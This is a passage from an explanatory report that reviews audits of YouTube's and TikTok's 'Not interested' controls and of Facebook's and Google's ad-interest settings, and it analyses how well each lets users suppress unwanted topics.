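The most promising explanation is repetition. Mozilla's volunteers each rejected about five videos over several months, presumably often on unrelated subjects. A Michigan account could object to one topic up to 40 times within a few hours. It had also watched only 40 videos, so it could have nearly as many objections as views, whereas the heavy viewer in the earlier example made five objections in 1,400 views.

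The results for the other buttons fit this explanation. Mozilla suggested that users might read "Don't recommend channel" as an instruction and "Not interested" as a preference. If YouTube's system treats the buttons this way, each press of "Don't recommend channel" deals with only one more channel, while presses of "Not interested" add up as evidence of a preference. Forty presses should then help "Not interested" far more. Consistent with this, the channel button scored 43 percent in Mozilla's study and 49 percent in Michigan's, while "Not interested" went from 11 to 88 percent. The closeness of 43 and 49 may be partly luck, since the two teams defined an unwanted video so differently.

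The Michigan data don't show how many presses it takes. The accounts pressed the button only when the homepage showed a video from a listed channel and otherwise refreshed the page, so each made at most 40 presses. The researchers also took no measurements between the first attempt and the last. Ten presses might have had nearly all the effect, or the topic might have persisted until the thirtieth.

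#### One video or a whole topic

Videos similar to one the user had rejected made up only about 2.3 percent of what YouTube recommended to Mozilla's placebo group. Some of them probably appeared because they were popular or related to something else the user liked, and rejecting one video would do little to stop those. A Michigan account was an easy case for YouTube because it had a single interest, inferred from one block of viewing, and all its objections concerned that interest.

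Still, pressing "Not interested" reduced the average shares of the alt-right, antitheism and the political right to below their levels from before the accounts had watched anything. It did more than undo the effect of the viewing, which suggests that the presses had an effect of their own and that the ease of the case doesn't fully explain the drop.

#### People who keep watching

The Michigan accounts watched no videos while they pressed "Not interested". Liu and colleagues note that some of Mozilla's volunteers, however, may have watched videos similar to those they had rejected, or used YouTube's own buttons alongside Mozilla's. Random assignment spreads such behaviour evenly across the groups, so the behaviour shouldn't create a false effect, but it can shrink a real one. If people in the placebo group sometimes pressed the real "Not interested" button too, Mozilla was comparing people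 who gave some feedback with people who gave slightly more.

For this reason, 11 percent probably understates what the button can do for a person who has stopped watching videos on a topic. It may be a good estimate of what an occasional press does for an ordinary user, who rejects a video and watches a similar one a few days later. The passage of time is a less likely explanation for the difference between the two studies. Liu and colleagues took their last measurement immediately after the presses, but Mozilla found only a small effect even in the first week.

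#### Homepage or everywhere

Mozilla's overall figures combine the homepage with the sidebar beside a playing video, while the Michigan study's 88 percent applies only to the homepage. In the sidebar, the Michigan study measured an average reduction of 9 percent for "Not interested", which is close to Mozilla's 11 percent and too small to distinguish from chance. If most of the recommendations Mozilla recorded came from the sidebar, its low overall figure would roughly match the Michigan results. But Mozilla found the homepage only slightly more responsive, so location can explain at most part of the difference.

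Repeated feedback on a single topic, with no viewing in between, seems to account for most of the gap, and the choice of page for some of the rest. This is a judgement from the pattern of results, because neither experiment varied these factors one at a time. The woman in the example falls between the two extremes, and it would be useful to know what happens there. She has years of mixed viewing, and might press "Not interested" on ten illness videos in a week while still using YouTube. The evidence gives her reason to keep pressing after the first few attempts fail, but it doesn't show how many presses she would need.

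### Watching something else instead

A user can also try to displace a topic by watching other videos instead of using the buttons. In the audit by Tomlein and colleagues, accounts that watched debunking videos got fewer conspiratorial recommendations. Haroon and colleagues (2023), in a similar audit of political videos, made a lopsided feed more balanced by having accounts watch mostly videos from the missing side. Liu and colleagues, who review both studies, observe that success varied and that the unwanted content never disappeared entirely.

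The researchers tried this on their own accounts with politically neutral news. The topic's share fell by 38 percent on average, but the fall was significant only for the political left and right. In three of the four topics, at least half of what remained came from channels the account had already watched. By contrast, using "Not interested" removed almost everything from the channels it was applied to.

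Crowding out is also slow. Liu and colleagues cite research in which it took at least ten minutes of viewing to change recommendations noticeably, whereas pressing a button takes seconds. And crowding out fills the feed with whatever the user watched instead, so a conspiracy theorist who watches debunkings still has a feed about the conspiracy. Similarly, the woman with the illness videos would gain little by switching to reassuring ones about recovery. She would need a different subject, preferably one she likes.

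### Changes to the buttons since 2022

YouTube has changed some of these controls since the experiments, especially on Shorts, its feed of short vertical videos. In December 2025 it was testing a single thumbs-down option in the Shorts three-dot menu that merged "Dislike" with "Not interested", according to Android Authority's *YouTube is changing how the Dislike button works on Shorts* (2025). In June 2026 it began removing the dislike button from Shorts altogether, as Dent reported in *YouTube Shorts nixes 'dislikes' and lets you double the playback speed* (2026).

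YouTube explained that a dislike could mean anything from bad sound to "not my cup of tea", and that it would rely on "Not Interested" and "Don't recommend this channel" as more precise controls. The 2022 results give this some support, since dislikes worked less well than "Not interested" in the Michigan experiment and about equally badly in Mozilla's. However, both remaining buttons are in the three-dot menu, and KNTS, in *YouTube Shorts gets Clear screen mode, 2x playback, and simpler feedback tools*, expected the change to annoy people who saw the dislike as their quickest way to object. The same article reports that "Not interested" will let viewers give more specific reasons, which could make it easier to work out what they objected to. Neither 2022 experiment reported separate results for Shorts, so their results don't show how well the remaining buttons work there.

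The dislike button remains on longer videos and live streams. In October 2026, some users thought YouTube had begun to hide it there as well. Schoon's *YouTube says it's not hiding the dislike button* (2026) reported the company's denial, and Schenck's *Put down your pitchforks* (2026) explained that the button had moved only on users' own uploads.

YouTube has disclosed little more about what pressing the buttons does. In March 2026 it published questions and answers about its controls. PPC Land (2026) noted that the document didn't specify whether pressing "Not interested" once is enough to change recommendations or how long a channel rejection lasts. The document also described no way to exclude a topic or keyword.

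The percentages from 2022 therefore describe a system that YouTube has had four years to change. Only a new test could show whether forty presses would still clear a homepage. Researchers still audit YouTube with automated accounts, but often for other purposes. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) is about the influence of news articles that people read on other sites, and *Empire Amplifier* (2026) examines what YouTube recommends to viewers in Kyrgyzstan.

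Liu and colleagues published their code, so another team could start from it, but keeping automated accounts from being banned may be harder now. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found earlier audits of TikTok hard to reproduce and their findings short-lived. During that study, TikTok banned five automated accounts towards the end of the test and 15 more after it. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers couldn't run the audit.

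## How TikTok's feed responds to disinterest and to renewed watching

In March and April 2025, Kaplan and colleagues tested what happens when a TikTok user rejects a topic and then starts watching it again, which neither of the 2022 YouTube studies had tested. They used automated accounts that simulated an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. They chose cooking as a common and mostly harmless topic, whereas fitness videos can promote unrealistic bodies and betting videos can encourage gambling. Most earlier audits had used TikTok's website, but they ran this one in the mobile app because about two thirds of TikTok's traffic comes from mobile devices.

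The experiment had three phases of 200 feed videos each. The accounts built up an interest in a topic in the first phase and rejected it in the second. In the third, some went back to watching the topic while the others kept rejecting it.

### One history, several accounts

A user who presses "Not interested" can't see what her feed would have looked like if she had only swiped past the video. Comparing two separately trained accounts is an unreliable substitute because TikTok chooses videos partly at random. Two accounts that watch every cooking video they are shown will soon have watched different ones, and a later difference between their feeds might come from that rather than from the button.

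To avoid this problem, Kaplan and colleagues recorded which feed videos one account had watched and which it had skipped, then copied that record to several new accounts. TikTok personalised each new feed as if that account had watched the videos itself. The new accounts then behaved differently from one another. Because they had all started with the same history, any difference between their feeds had to come from their later behaviour or from chance.

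To check the method, the team compared a cooking account with four copies of it and three new accounts with no history. They looked at the next 200 videos TikTok had queued for each account, without sending TikTok any signal about whether the account watched them. The copies had far more cooking videos in their feeds than the new accounts did, and they did not differ significantly from each other or from the original.

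The copies in the main experiment started with slightly less evidence of interest than the original account had given, because the copying could transfer videos watched in its feed but not videos found through search.

### How fast an interest forms

In the first phase, one account per topic searched for its topic and watched the first 25 results. Each account then went through 200 videos in its For You feed, watching those on its topic to the end and skipping the rest within two seconds. A baseline account skipped every video.

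| Topic | Videos on the topic, out of 200 | Share of the feed | Share in the baseline feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 89 | 44.5% | 8.5% |
| Sports betting | 89 | 44.5% | 1.5% |
| Fitness | 76 | 38% | 1.5% |

Cooking videos were about five times as common as in the baseline feed, and sports betting videos about thirty times as common. These accounts had not liked a video or followed anyone, so apart from the search, TikTok could infer their interests only from what they watched.

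The percentages are rough because each comes from a single account. The figure for cooking is probably also too low. ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo classified each video as on or off topic using its description, hashtags and similar text. In a comparison with four human raters, it missed about a fifth of the cooking videos. If it missed the same share in the feed, cooking videos made up a little over half of the feed.

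In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried to find when such a rise begins. Their study, published in *EPJ Data Science* in February 2026, used 42 automated accounts on TikTok's website in the summer of 2024. Each account was assigned an interest in gaming, food or both, and most watched around 3,000 videos over about a week. When a video matched its assigned interest, the account liked it, rewatched it up to three times and followed its creator. It skipped all other videos after 5 to 10 percent of their length.

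On average, TikTok began to recommend significantly more gaming after about 66 videos and more food after 140. For accounts with both interests, the rise began after about 93. Most accounts reached this point within 200 videos, or roughly an hour and a half of browsing. Over the whole test, gaming made up 67.4 percent of the videos shown to the gaming accounts, and food 52.3 percent of those shown to the food accounts. The team couldn't compare this with the feeds of accounts with no particular interest, because TikTok kept removing them.

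Once the interest had formed, the most recent video had little effect on the topic of the next one. The next video was about food 56 percent of the time after a food video, and 49.7 percent of the time after an unrelated video that the account had left early. For gaming, the figures were 68.4 and 67 percent. This suggests that TikTok was relying more on the accumulated record than on the latest reaction, so a user probably can't change the subject by quickly swiping past one video.

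These accounts gave much stronger signs of interest than most people do, but the likes and follows may not have mattered much. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* repeated experiments from more than three years earlier and found that watching had the strongest effect on the feed, especially watching a video for longer or more than once. Boeker and Urman's original 2022 audit had found that following a creator had the most influence. The change could reflect a new algorithm or a fault in the test. TikTok's own records on the newer study's accounts showed that it might have ignored some of their likes and follows, and following didn't seem to work on the website even for ordinary users. It therefore remains unclear how watching compares with following. The first phase of Kaplan's audit doesn't depend on that comparison, because its accounts never liked or followed and their feeds filled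 up anyway.

The woman who spent two weeks on videos about her relative's illness will have given TikTok far more evidence than any of this required.

### Skipping compared with "Not interested"

Before the main experiment, Kaplan and colleagues ran a smaller test with six copies of the cooking account. Two kept watching cooking videos, two skipped them, and two watched each one and then marked it "Not interested", which sent TikTok conflicting signals.

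Each pair of accounts saw 400 videos. Cooking made up 30.5 percent of them (122 videos) for the pair that kept watching cooking videos, 16 percent (64) for the pair that skipped them, and 4.75 percent (19) for the pair that pressed "Not interested". Compared with continued watching, skipping reduced the number of cooking videos by 47.5 percent, and pressing "Not interested" reduced it by 84.4 percent. The accounts that pressed the button did not see significantly more cooking videos than accounts that had never shown an interest in cooking.

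The comparison with accounts that kept watching matters because their share of cooking videos was also well below the first phase's 44.5 percent. The copies' lack of the searched videos may explain this, or it may be chance. Using the first phase as the baseline would make it seem that skipping cut cooking videos by 64 percent, but some of that drop would have happened without skipping.

The counts also give a rough idea of how many presses it takes to remove an interest. If the two accounts rejected all 19 cooking videos they saw, they pressed "Not interested" fewer than ten times each on average. The YouTube audit could only establish that up to 40 presses were enough. A person may need more than ten, though, because these accounts built up their interest in one session of 200 videos, and a user with years of viewing has a much longer record to outweigh.

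The main experiment repeated the comparison fifteen times, five for each topic, with new copies every time. Both kinds of rejection reduced how much of the topic appeared over 200 videos. "Not interested" did significantly better than skipping in three of the five cooking runs, three of the five fitness runs and four of the five betting runs. In the remaining five runs, skipping worked about as well.

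This result favors the button less decisively than the first test did. However, the audit may understate the button's potential effect, because its accounts watched every video before rejecting it and so sent TikTok mixed signals. The audit had no accounts that avoided this by pressing "Not interested" within the first second.

Two users with the same history can press the same button and get noticeably different results. All five of the audit's runs on a topic started from the same copied history, and the accounts followed the same rules, yet the button beat skipping in one run and not in another. The difference could be due to chance or to the supply of videos on different days. TikTok also doesn't give everybody the same system. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report on a control group of about 10 percent of users, from whom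 TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Nobody outside the company knows whether the audit's accounts fell into different groups of this kind.

### When an account watches the topic again

The last phase followed on the same day. In each pair, one account kept rejecting the topic, while the other stopped rejecting it and watched every video on it to the end. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse only if the second account saw more videos on the topic than the first and the difference was significant at the 99 percent confidence level. For example, if the first account saw 10 such videos out of 200, the second had to see at least 25.

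| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| All topics | 11 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

In 10 of the 15 runs where the account had earlier pressed "Not interested", there was no measurable relapse, even though the account was now watching everything it had rejected. Skipping gave much weaker protection, with 11 relapses compared with 5 for "Not interested". The difference is probably real but not certain. If the two methods were equally effective, a gap at least this large would occur about 7 percent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small counts. The numbers for single topics are too small to support a ranking.

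Kaplan and colleagues write in their abstract that many accounts' feeds were "dominated" by the topic again, but their definition of a relapse includes milder cases. In the example above, 25 videos would be an eighth of the feed. The test compares one account with just one other and treats the 200 videos as independent draws, although each depends on what the account did with earlier ones. Chance drift in a feed could therefore produce an apparent relapse or hide a real one.

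The button's advantage may come partly from usually leaving fewer videos on the topic in the feed, since an account can only return to a topic if TikTok still shows it some videos to watch. The researchers limited the rejection phase to 200 videos partly because too much negative feedback might have left the accounts with no videos on the topic in the last phase. A user who kept rejecting the topic for longer might therefore be less likely to relapse than these accounts were.

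The audit doesn't settle why fitness came back in four of the five runs after skipping while sports betting rarely did. A low supply of betting videos might be part of the reason, but the baseline feed of 200 videos contained only three on each topic. TikTok's rules on when people can share gambling content may also limit how often betting videos appear, but the rules cover content about body image too.

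### Does the effect fade by itself?

News reports gave many readers the impression that users have to keep pressing TikTok's "Not interested" button to keep unwanted videos away. Ammon News' *TikTok's "Not Interested" buttons fails you in merely a few minutes* (2026) described the button as giving "only temporary relief", with unwanted videos returning minutes after a user stops using it. In Hungary, PCWPlus' *Pár perc alatt elbukhat a TikTok „Nem érdekel” gombja* gave the same account.

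The audit doesn't show whether a topic returns when a user rejects it for a while and then stops, without watching any more of it. Most people would do this after losing interest, but no account in the audit did. The accounts in which a topic returned had gone back to watching it, and they watched every such video to the end.

The misreading started in coverage from the researchers' own university. Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* warned near the top that rejected topics may reappear "within minutes after stopping", but explained only further down that one group of accounts had "simply watched the videos instead". The paper's abstract leaves out the watching and attributes the topics' return to accounts that "cease to indicate disinterest".

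The accounts that used "Not interested" watched the videos before rejecting them. In the last phase, they kept watching but stopped pressing the button, and the topic sometimes came back. TikTok was then receiving a series of completed views without any rejections, whereas a user who swipes past such videos signals disinterest.

Testing whether the effects fade would be awkward through ordinary scrolling, because TikTok treats skipping a video as a sign of disinterest and finishing it as a sign of interest. Researchers could avoid this by using the technique Kaplan's team used to check its copies. They could leave an account alone for a day or a month after its last rejection, then look at the videos TikTok has lined up without reporting any viewing. The published experiments include no such test, and the last two phases of each run took place on the same day, so they don't show how well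 any of the effects last over weeks.

A European investigation has gone further than the audit, but with less public evidence. On November 6, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more of a kind of content the more a user interacts with it, which can harm people when the content is about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin reported that the Commission also concluded that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. The Commission's investigators obtained internal company documents and analysed around 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists.

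The Commission has kept its specific test methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them, so outsiders can't tell whether its test accounts had gone back to watching the content. If they had, the Commission may have found the same thing as Kaplan's team. Otherwise, it has evidence that the effect of expressing disinterest fades even without renewed watching, which would be a new and more serious finding.

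TikTok did not immediately answer Martin's request for comment and had not replied to Northeastern Global News about the audit before its article came out, so it could still dispute the finding.

### Whether a return is a fault

TikTok's system arguably did what it should. During the last phase, an account watched every betting video it received and objected to none of them, just as a person who had changed her mind might. Someone who rejects cooking videos during a diet may want them back in a month, and she would be annoyed if her old objections still blocked them. A system that learns from behaviour has to let new evidence outweigh old evidence at some point. In ten of the fifteen runs with the button, 200 videos of renewed watching did not produce a measurable relapse.

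The opposing case starts from people who don't trust themselves to skip certain videos. Kaplan and colleagues use the word "relapse" for a return to a behaviour or interest that the user had "tried to curb". A man who is trying to give up gambling may press "Not interested" because he knows that he will watch a betting video if one appears. Watching one is the lapse he wanted the button to prevent, so a system is wrong to treat it as a change of mind. According to Martin, the Commission similarly wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly ask for, not on how long they watch.

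In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (2026), Trattner, who researches news recommendation, argues that reducing a topic, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice are different requests, and that platforms should make clear which one a control carries out. An explicit pause or removal should last for its stated term unless the user deliberately changes it, and reading one related article shouldn't end it. A softer "show less" preference can keep adapting to behaviour, as long as users know that it will.

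By that standard, "Not interested" belongs to neither group, because the label specifies no duration or scope. If it means "show me less of this for now", a return after extensive watching is ordinary learning, but even five relapses in fifteen runs are too many if it means "stop showing me this". Piotr Sapiezynski, who co-wrote the audit, told Northeastern Global News that a button has to do what it promises, and that otherwise it is a "dark pattern" (a design that misleads users) and violates the Digital Services Act. That argument depends on agreement about what "Not interested" means. The Commission's case against TikTok has a different legal basis. As Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, it concerns TikTok's duties to assess and reduce the risks of its recommendation system.

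Even if a user's disinterest is only a soft preference, bringing a topic back after they watch one video on it would be harder to defend than bringing it back after long viewing. The audit can't distinguish these cases because its accounts watched every video on the topic and the researchers compared totals over 200 videos.

The relapse counts also do not translate directly into risks for real users, who differ from the automated accounts in ways that can raise or lower the risk. A person who rejects betting videos and discovers that she likes gardening videos gives TikTok something else to recommend, which the automated accounts never did, and this should make a relapse less likely. But someone who objects only now and then starts with weaker protection than these accounts had.

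## Why removing an interest on Facebook may not remove the ads

Both the advertiser and Facebook determine who sees an ad on Facebook, whereas TikTok alone chooses the videos on its For You page. The advertiser decides who may see the ad, and Facebook decides which of those people actually do. If a user deletes an interest such as "oncology" from her ad settings, advertisers can no longer use that label to reach her, but Facebook's estimate of how she will respond to an ad about cancer may not change.

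### Who may see an ad and who does

Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023) explain in *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* that the advertiser defines an eligible audience and sets a budget and a goal, such as visits to its website. The platform then picks who in that audience sees the ad. Researchers call the advertiser's choice ad targeting and the platform's choice ad delivery.

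Removing an interest may not remove the related ads, because interests are only one of several ways advertisers can choose their audience. Open Rights Group's *Profiling by Proxy* (2025) describes how advertisers select from long lists of interests that Meta's AI has assigned to users. According to Instagram's help page on ads, advertisers can also choose people by age and location, upload a list of email addresses, reach people who have visited their website, or ask for a "lookalike" audience that resembles their existing customers.

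Advertisers may also choose interests that have no obvious connection with the product. The Markup's *How Big Pharma Finds Sick Users on Facebook* (2021) found that ads for Merck's cancer drug Keytruda targeted people interested in the chemical industry, Corona beer and bourbon, among other things. A woman who had deleted every cancer-related interest could still have been eligible for those ads because of an interest in bourbon. Other ads used interests that matched the condition. An ad for Syprine, which treats a rare genetic condition, targeted people interested in "genetic disorder", and The Markup also found ads for HIV therapies that targeted Germans with interests such as "National AIDS Trust". Deleting those interests should have worked against at least those campaigns.

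Some advertisers hardly narrow their audience. Ali and colleagues collected ads from 132 Facebook users between November 2021 and September 2022 and classified more than 32,000 of them. They called an ad problematic if it belonged to a category that participants especially disliked, such as clickbait, deceptive offers, or sensitive subjects like weight loss and gambling. For 22 percent of the problematic ads, the advertiser had set no specific targeting, so users couldn't have avoided them by deleting an interest. Among ads open to every adult in the United States, some demographic groups still saw certain problematic kinds more often than others, so Facebook's delivery must have contributed to the difference.

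However, Ali and colleagues also found that advertisers targeted ads on sensitive subjects much more narrowly than neutral ads. Removing an interest may therefore do more to reduce sensitive ads, which are the ones people are most likely to want removed.

### How the auction ranks the ads

When a space for an ad comes up in a user's feed, Meta gathers the ads for which she is eligible and enters them in an auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for each ad's score:

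total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The bid is the amount the advertiser will pay for a result, such as a sale. The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to produce that result. Ad quality is Meta's score for the ad, based partly on how people react to it, including whether they hide it. The ad with the highest total gets the space. Most advertisers set a budget and let Meta bid for each user, without learning the individual bids.

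Suppose a private clinic and a cookware shop compete for an ad space in the feed of the woman who researched her relative's illness.

| Ad | Bid | Estimated action rate | Ad quality | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookware | $5 | 1% | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Clinic | $20 | 0.4% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Clinic, with a lower prediction | $20 | 0.25% | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The clinic's ad wins at first because a patient is worth more to the clinic than a customer is to the shop, even though the woman is more likely to buy a pan than to book an appointment. She then deletes "oncology" from her interests. If the clinic had used that interest to target her, its ad drops out of the auction and she sees the ad for pans. But if the clinic had targeted all women over 30 in her city, its ad stays in the auction and still scores 0.09. She would stop seeing it only if Meta's estimate of her chance of booking also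 fell, for example to 0.25 percent.

Meta decides whether deleting the label lowers the prediction. Its help page for Instagram gives "your activity on and off Meta technologies" as an example of what the models consider, along with unspecified other factors. Deleting the label doesn't delete that activity. Meta could treat the deletion as evidence that she won't respond to such ads, much as Google's engineers trained a model on dislikes, but the help page doesn't mention this. Hiding the clinic's ad counts towards the ad's quality score, but so does the feedback of everyone else who sees it.

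### When advertisers name no interests

Facebook has long encouraged advertisers to let its software choose their audience. Facebook's *Understanding Liquidity* (2019) told them that ads reach the most valuable people when humans "take their hands off the controls". In 2022 Meta introduced Advantage+ Audiences, which finds audiences for advertisers who don't specify any interests or demographics. According to *Why am I Still Seeing This* (Castleman and Korolova, 2024), the tool relies on users' browsing, their past "conversions" (purchases or other results that advertisers want), and how similar users have interacted with ads.

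An interest label may then have no effect on who is eligible to see an ad. If the clinic in the example used Advantage+ Audiences, its ad would still enter the auction even if the woman deleted all her labels.

Castleman and Korolova attribute the change partly to enthusiasm for AI and partly to two outside pressures. The first was privacy. Apple's App Tracking Transparency policy left Meta with less direct access to user data, especially from advertisers, so it needed other ways to find an audience. The second was concern that advertisers were using targeting to discriminate. Meta settled a case with the National Fair Housing Alliance in 2019 and another with the US Department of Justice in 2022, and it removed thousands of targeting categories between 2022 and 2024. The Facebook document from 2019 suggests that the company already wanted the change, partly for commercial reasons, and that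 these pressures sped it up.

These reforms protect users because advertisers can't target or exclude people by a category that no longer exists. But they also leave users fewer labels to see and switch off, and they don't stop the delivery system from learning a similar pattern from users' behaviour.

### Dating ads on Google in 2014

The oldest of these tests had the most encouraging result for users. In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2015) used automated browsers to test Google's Ad Settings, a page where users could view and edit the interests Google had inferred. The browsers visited websites about dating, which added a dating interest to their settings. Half then removed the interest, and all of them collected the ads Google served on the *Times of India* website.

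The browsers that kept the interest received 994 ads, of which 109 contained words such as "dating" or "romance". Those that removed it received 952 ads, of which 34 contained such words. Removal reduced the share from 11 to 3.6 percent, a statistically significant fall of about two thirds. In an earlier run with a different dating site, an ad titled "Are You Single?" appeared 2,433 times for the browsers that kept the interest and 78 times for those that removed it.

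Datta and colleagues had less success when they tested weight loss. In one test, the browsers that removed their fitness interests received 21 fitness ads, slightly more than the 16 the other browsers received. With a longer list of keywords, the browsers that removed their interests received 2 and the others received 15. Neither difference was significant.

Another experiment showed that the settings page could omit the reason for the ads. When 500 browsers visited sites on substance abuse, 16 percent of the ads they later saw were for a single rehabilitation centre, Watershed Rehab. Browsers that hadn't visited the sites saw none of its ads. Yet the visitors' settings pages listed no interests, so a user would have had nothing to remove. The researchers suspected remarketing, in which an advertiser pays to show ads to people who have visited its website, because Watershed's site was among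 those visited.

The dating result shows that deleting a label can substantially reduce ads on a subject, but the result might not carry over to Facebook today. Each browser picked up its interest from one or two websites and didn't return to them after the interest was removed. The test lasted about an hour, too short for new labels to build up. Google's system in 2014 may also have relied on interest labels much more than current systems do.

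### Joanna's ads in 2021

Joanna, the Facebook user whose ads the Panoptykon Foundation studied, had lost a parent to cancer and had since become a mother. According to EDRi, about one in five of the ads she saw were about health. Some showed terminally ill children. Facebook had assigned her 21 health-related interests, including "oncology", "cancer awareness" and "spinal muscular atrophy".

When she switched off the health interests, the ads that used those labels disappeared, but Facebook then inferred new ones, including "Intensive Care Unit" and "Magnetic Resonance Imaging". She also asked to see fewer ads about parenting. These became less common for a while and then returned, and "Parenting" and "Childcare" appeared as new interests. Neither change seemed to affect the ads that troubled her most, which were about the health of unborn babies and infants.

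Sapiezynski reports in *Individual and Societal Effects of Ad Delivery Algorithms* that parenting, adult health and infant health together made up 38 percent of Joanna's ads at the start, 22 percent a week after she had disabled all the relevant interests, and 35 percent after a month. She saw more than 2,000 ads in two months, or roughly 230 a week, so the fall to 22 percent is too large to be chance. An ad campaign that ended that week could still have caused it.

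The ads may have returned because each new label gave advertisers another way to reach her. Another possible reason is delivery, Facebook's selection of who sees an ad among the people it could be shown to. Sapiezynski gives the example of a crowdfunding appeal for someone with leukaemia. Facebook's explanation for the ad at first listed her gender, her location in Poland, and interests in "Neoplasm" and "Leukemia". After she disabled her interests, she could still get the appeal, but the explanation listed only her gender and location. Millions of women in Poland fitted that description, and Facebook presumably still predicted that she was more likely than most of them to respond.

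Panoptykon concluded that the settings limit advertisers but do not change Facebook's own profiling and ad delivery. The ads that used the removed labels did stop, which fits this conclusion better than the idea that the settings did nothing. The conclusion is still an inference from one person's feed. Joanna formally asked Facebook which data it had used to choose her ads and infer her interests, but she had received no meaningful answer when the study was published.

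### Suggested posts in 2023

Panoptykon's second study examined the posts that Facebook marks as "suggested for you", not ads. A different system selects these posts. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes software that predicts what a user is "most likely to be interested in or engage with", and states that this software doesn't choose the ads. No advertiser targets these posts, so the study could test how Facebook's own recommendations respond to a user's objection.

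According to Panoptykon Foundation's *Martwisz się o zdrowie?* (2023), a user with health anxiety, again called Joanna, received over 2,500 suggested posts in just under two months in June and July 2023. Of these, 1,416, or about 27 a day, were on subjects she had identified as distressing. They included headlines about a 29-year-old whose back pain turned out to be inoperable lung cancer and a couple who died within four hours of each other after a dream holiday.

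For one week she clicked "I don't want to see this" on every post about death or illness. Then she stopped and waited, but such posts didn't become rarer. She said she sometimes saw more than ten posts in a week about the same accident or murder. The foundation published only a total for the whole period, so the size of any change after the clicking is unknown. Even so, objecting to every such post for a week is far more effort than most users would make.

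Panoptykon Foundation suggested that clicking the button is itself a form of engagement, so a system built to find engaging posts responds by showing more of the same. The study had no way to test this hypothesis. Sapiezynski gave a slightly different explanation in the same document. He said that Joanna's history still resembled the histories of people who had engaged with such posts, so the algorithm continued to treat her as one of them. On his account, the algorithm might give her rejection too little weight, without treating it as a sign of interest.

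That weaker version seems more likely. YouTube and TikTok users who objected to a topic generally saw less of it, and X gives a predicted "not interested" a large negative weight, so it would be odd for Facebook to treat a rejection as approval. A mixture of the two is also possible. Joanna had to stop scrolling and open a menu to reject a post, and Facebook might have counted the extra seconds as interest. Researchers could test this with copied accounts like those in the TikTok audit.

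### A randomised test of "See less"

Castleman and Korolova, at Princeton University, tested Facebook's control for ad topics on a larger group in early 2024. Facebook promises users who mark a topic "See less" that they "won't get as many ads about that topic" and that advertisers can't target them based on an interest in it, but it warns that some ads about the topic may still appear.

The researchers recruited 201 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They assigned the topic of parenting to 110 parents of young children, and body weight control to the other 91, who had dieted before and were interested in fitness. Everyone shared ads from their Facebook feed in three rounds about a week apart. In the second round, the researchers asked a randomly chosen half of each group to mark their topic "See less". 46 people did so for parenting and 28 for weight control.

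Each ad then received a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for how closely it related to the topic. The table shows the average score for each round, in order, as a percentage.

| Group | Before | Just after | A week later | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parenting, "See less" | 16.3 | 10.8 | 13.9 | -2.4 |
| Parenting, no action | 13.0 | 12.3 | 19.1 | +6.1 |
| Weight control, "See less" | 3.8 | 6.0 | 11.4 | +7.6 |
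| Weight control, no action | 2.9 | 12.0 | 16.1 | +13.2 |

Castleman and Korolova found no significant difference between people who had used the "See less" control and those who hadn't, and describe this as evidence that the control is ineffective, but their numbers are less conclusive. Parenting ads fell by 2.4 percentage points among people who pressed "See less" and rose by 6.1 among those who did nothing, a difference of 8.5 points in the direction expected if the control works. Weight control ads increased in both groups, but by 5.6 points less among people who had pressed "See less".

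If the groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the estimated effect of "See less" was a 38 percent reduction in parenting ads and a 33 percent reduction in weight control ads. Those would be real reductions, though disappointing to a user who wanted the ads gone. But the study can't establish that "See less" had any effect. If it had none, differences as large as those tested would still arise by chance about 23 percent of the time for parenting and 13 percent for weight control.

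#### Too few ads

The main weakness is that each participant shared only eight ads in the first round and seven in each of the others. A single ad on the topic therefore changed a person's share in the last round by 14 percentage points, much more than the effect the researchers were looking for. Over seven ads, the estimated effects amount to about 0.6 fewer parenting ads and 0.4 fewer weight control ads per person. Castleman and Korolova acknowledge the small number of ads and suggest following people for longer, as Panoptykon did, and recruiting more participants.

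Most people also had no ads on their topic to remove. In the first round, 62 of the 110 people in the parenting group and 79 of the 91 in the weight control group saw none.

#### The visits to advertisers' sites

Some people had no relevant ads, so the researchers asked them to visit the websites of companies such as Pampers and WeightWatchers. They chose sites that used the Meta Pixel, code that reports visits to Meta. These visits probably explain much of the increase in weight control ads in both groups.

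Because of these visits, for most of the weight control group the study tested whether "See less" could limit ads on a topic while the user was giving new evidence of interest in it. Castleman and Korolova argue that browsing shouldn't weaken "See less", and Facebook's promise contains no exception for people who visit such sites. But someone who marks "See less" after losing a pregnancy and avoids every website about babies might get a better result than these participants.

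The instructions may also have hidden part of the effect of "See less". In the last round, the researchers again asked people who had seen no ads on their topic to visit the sites. If "See less" had cleared the ads from someone's feed, that person was therefore more likely to be asked to make visits that could bring the ads back.

#### Young mothers

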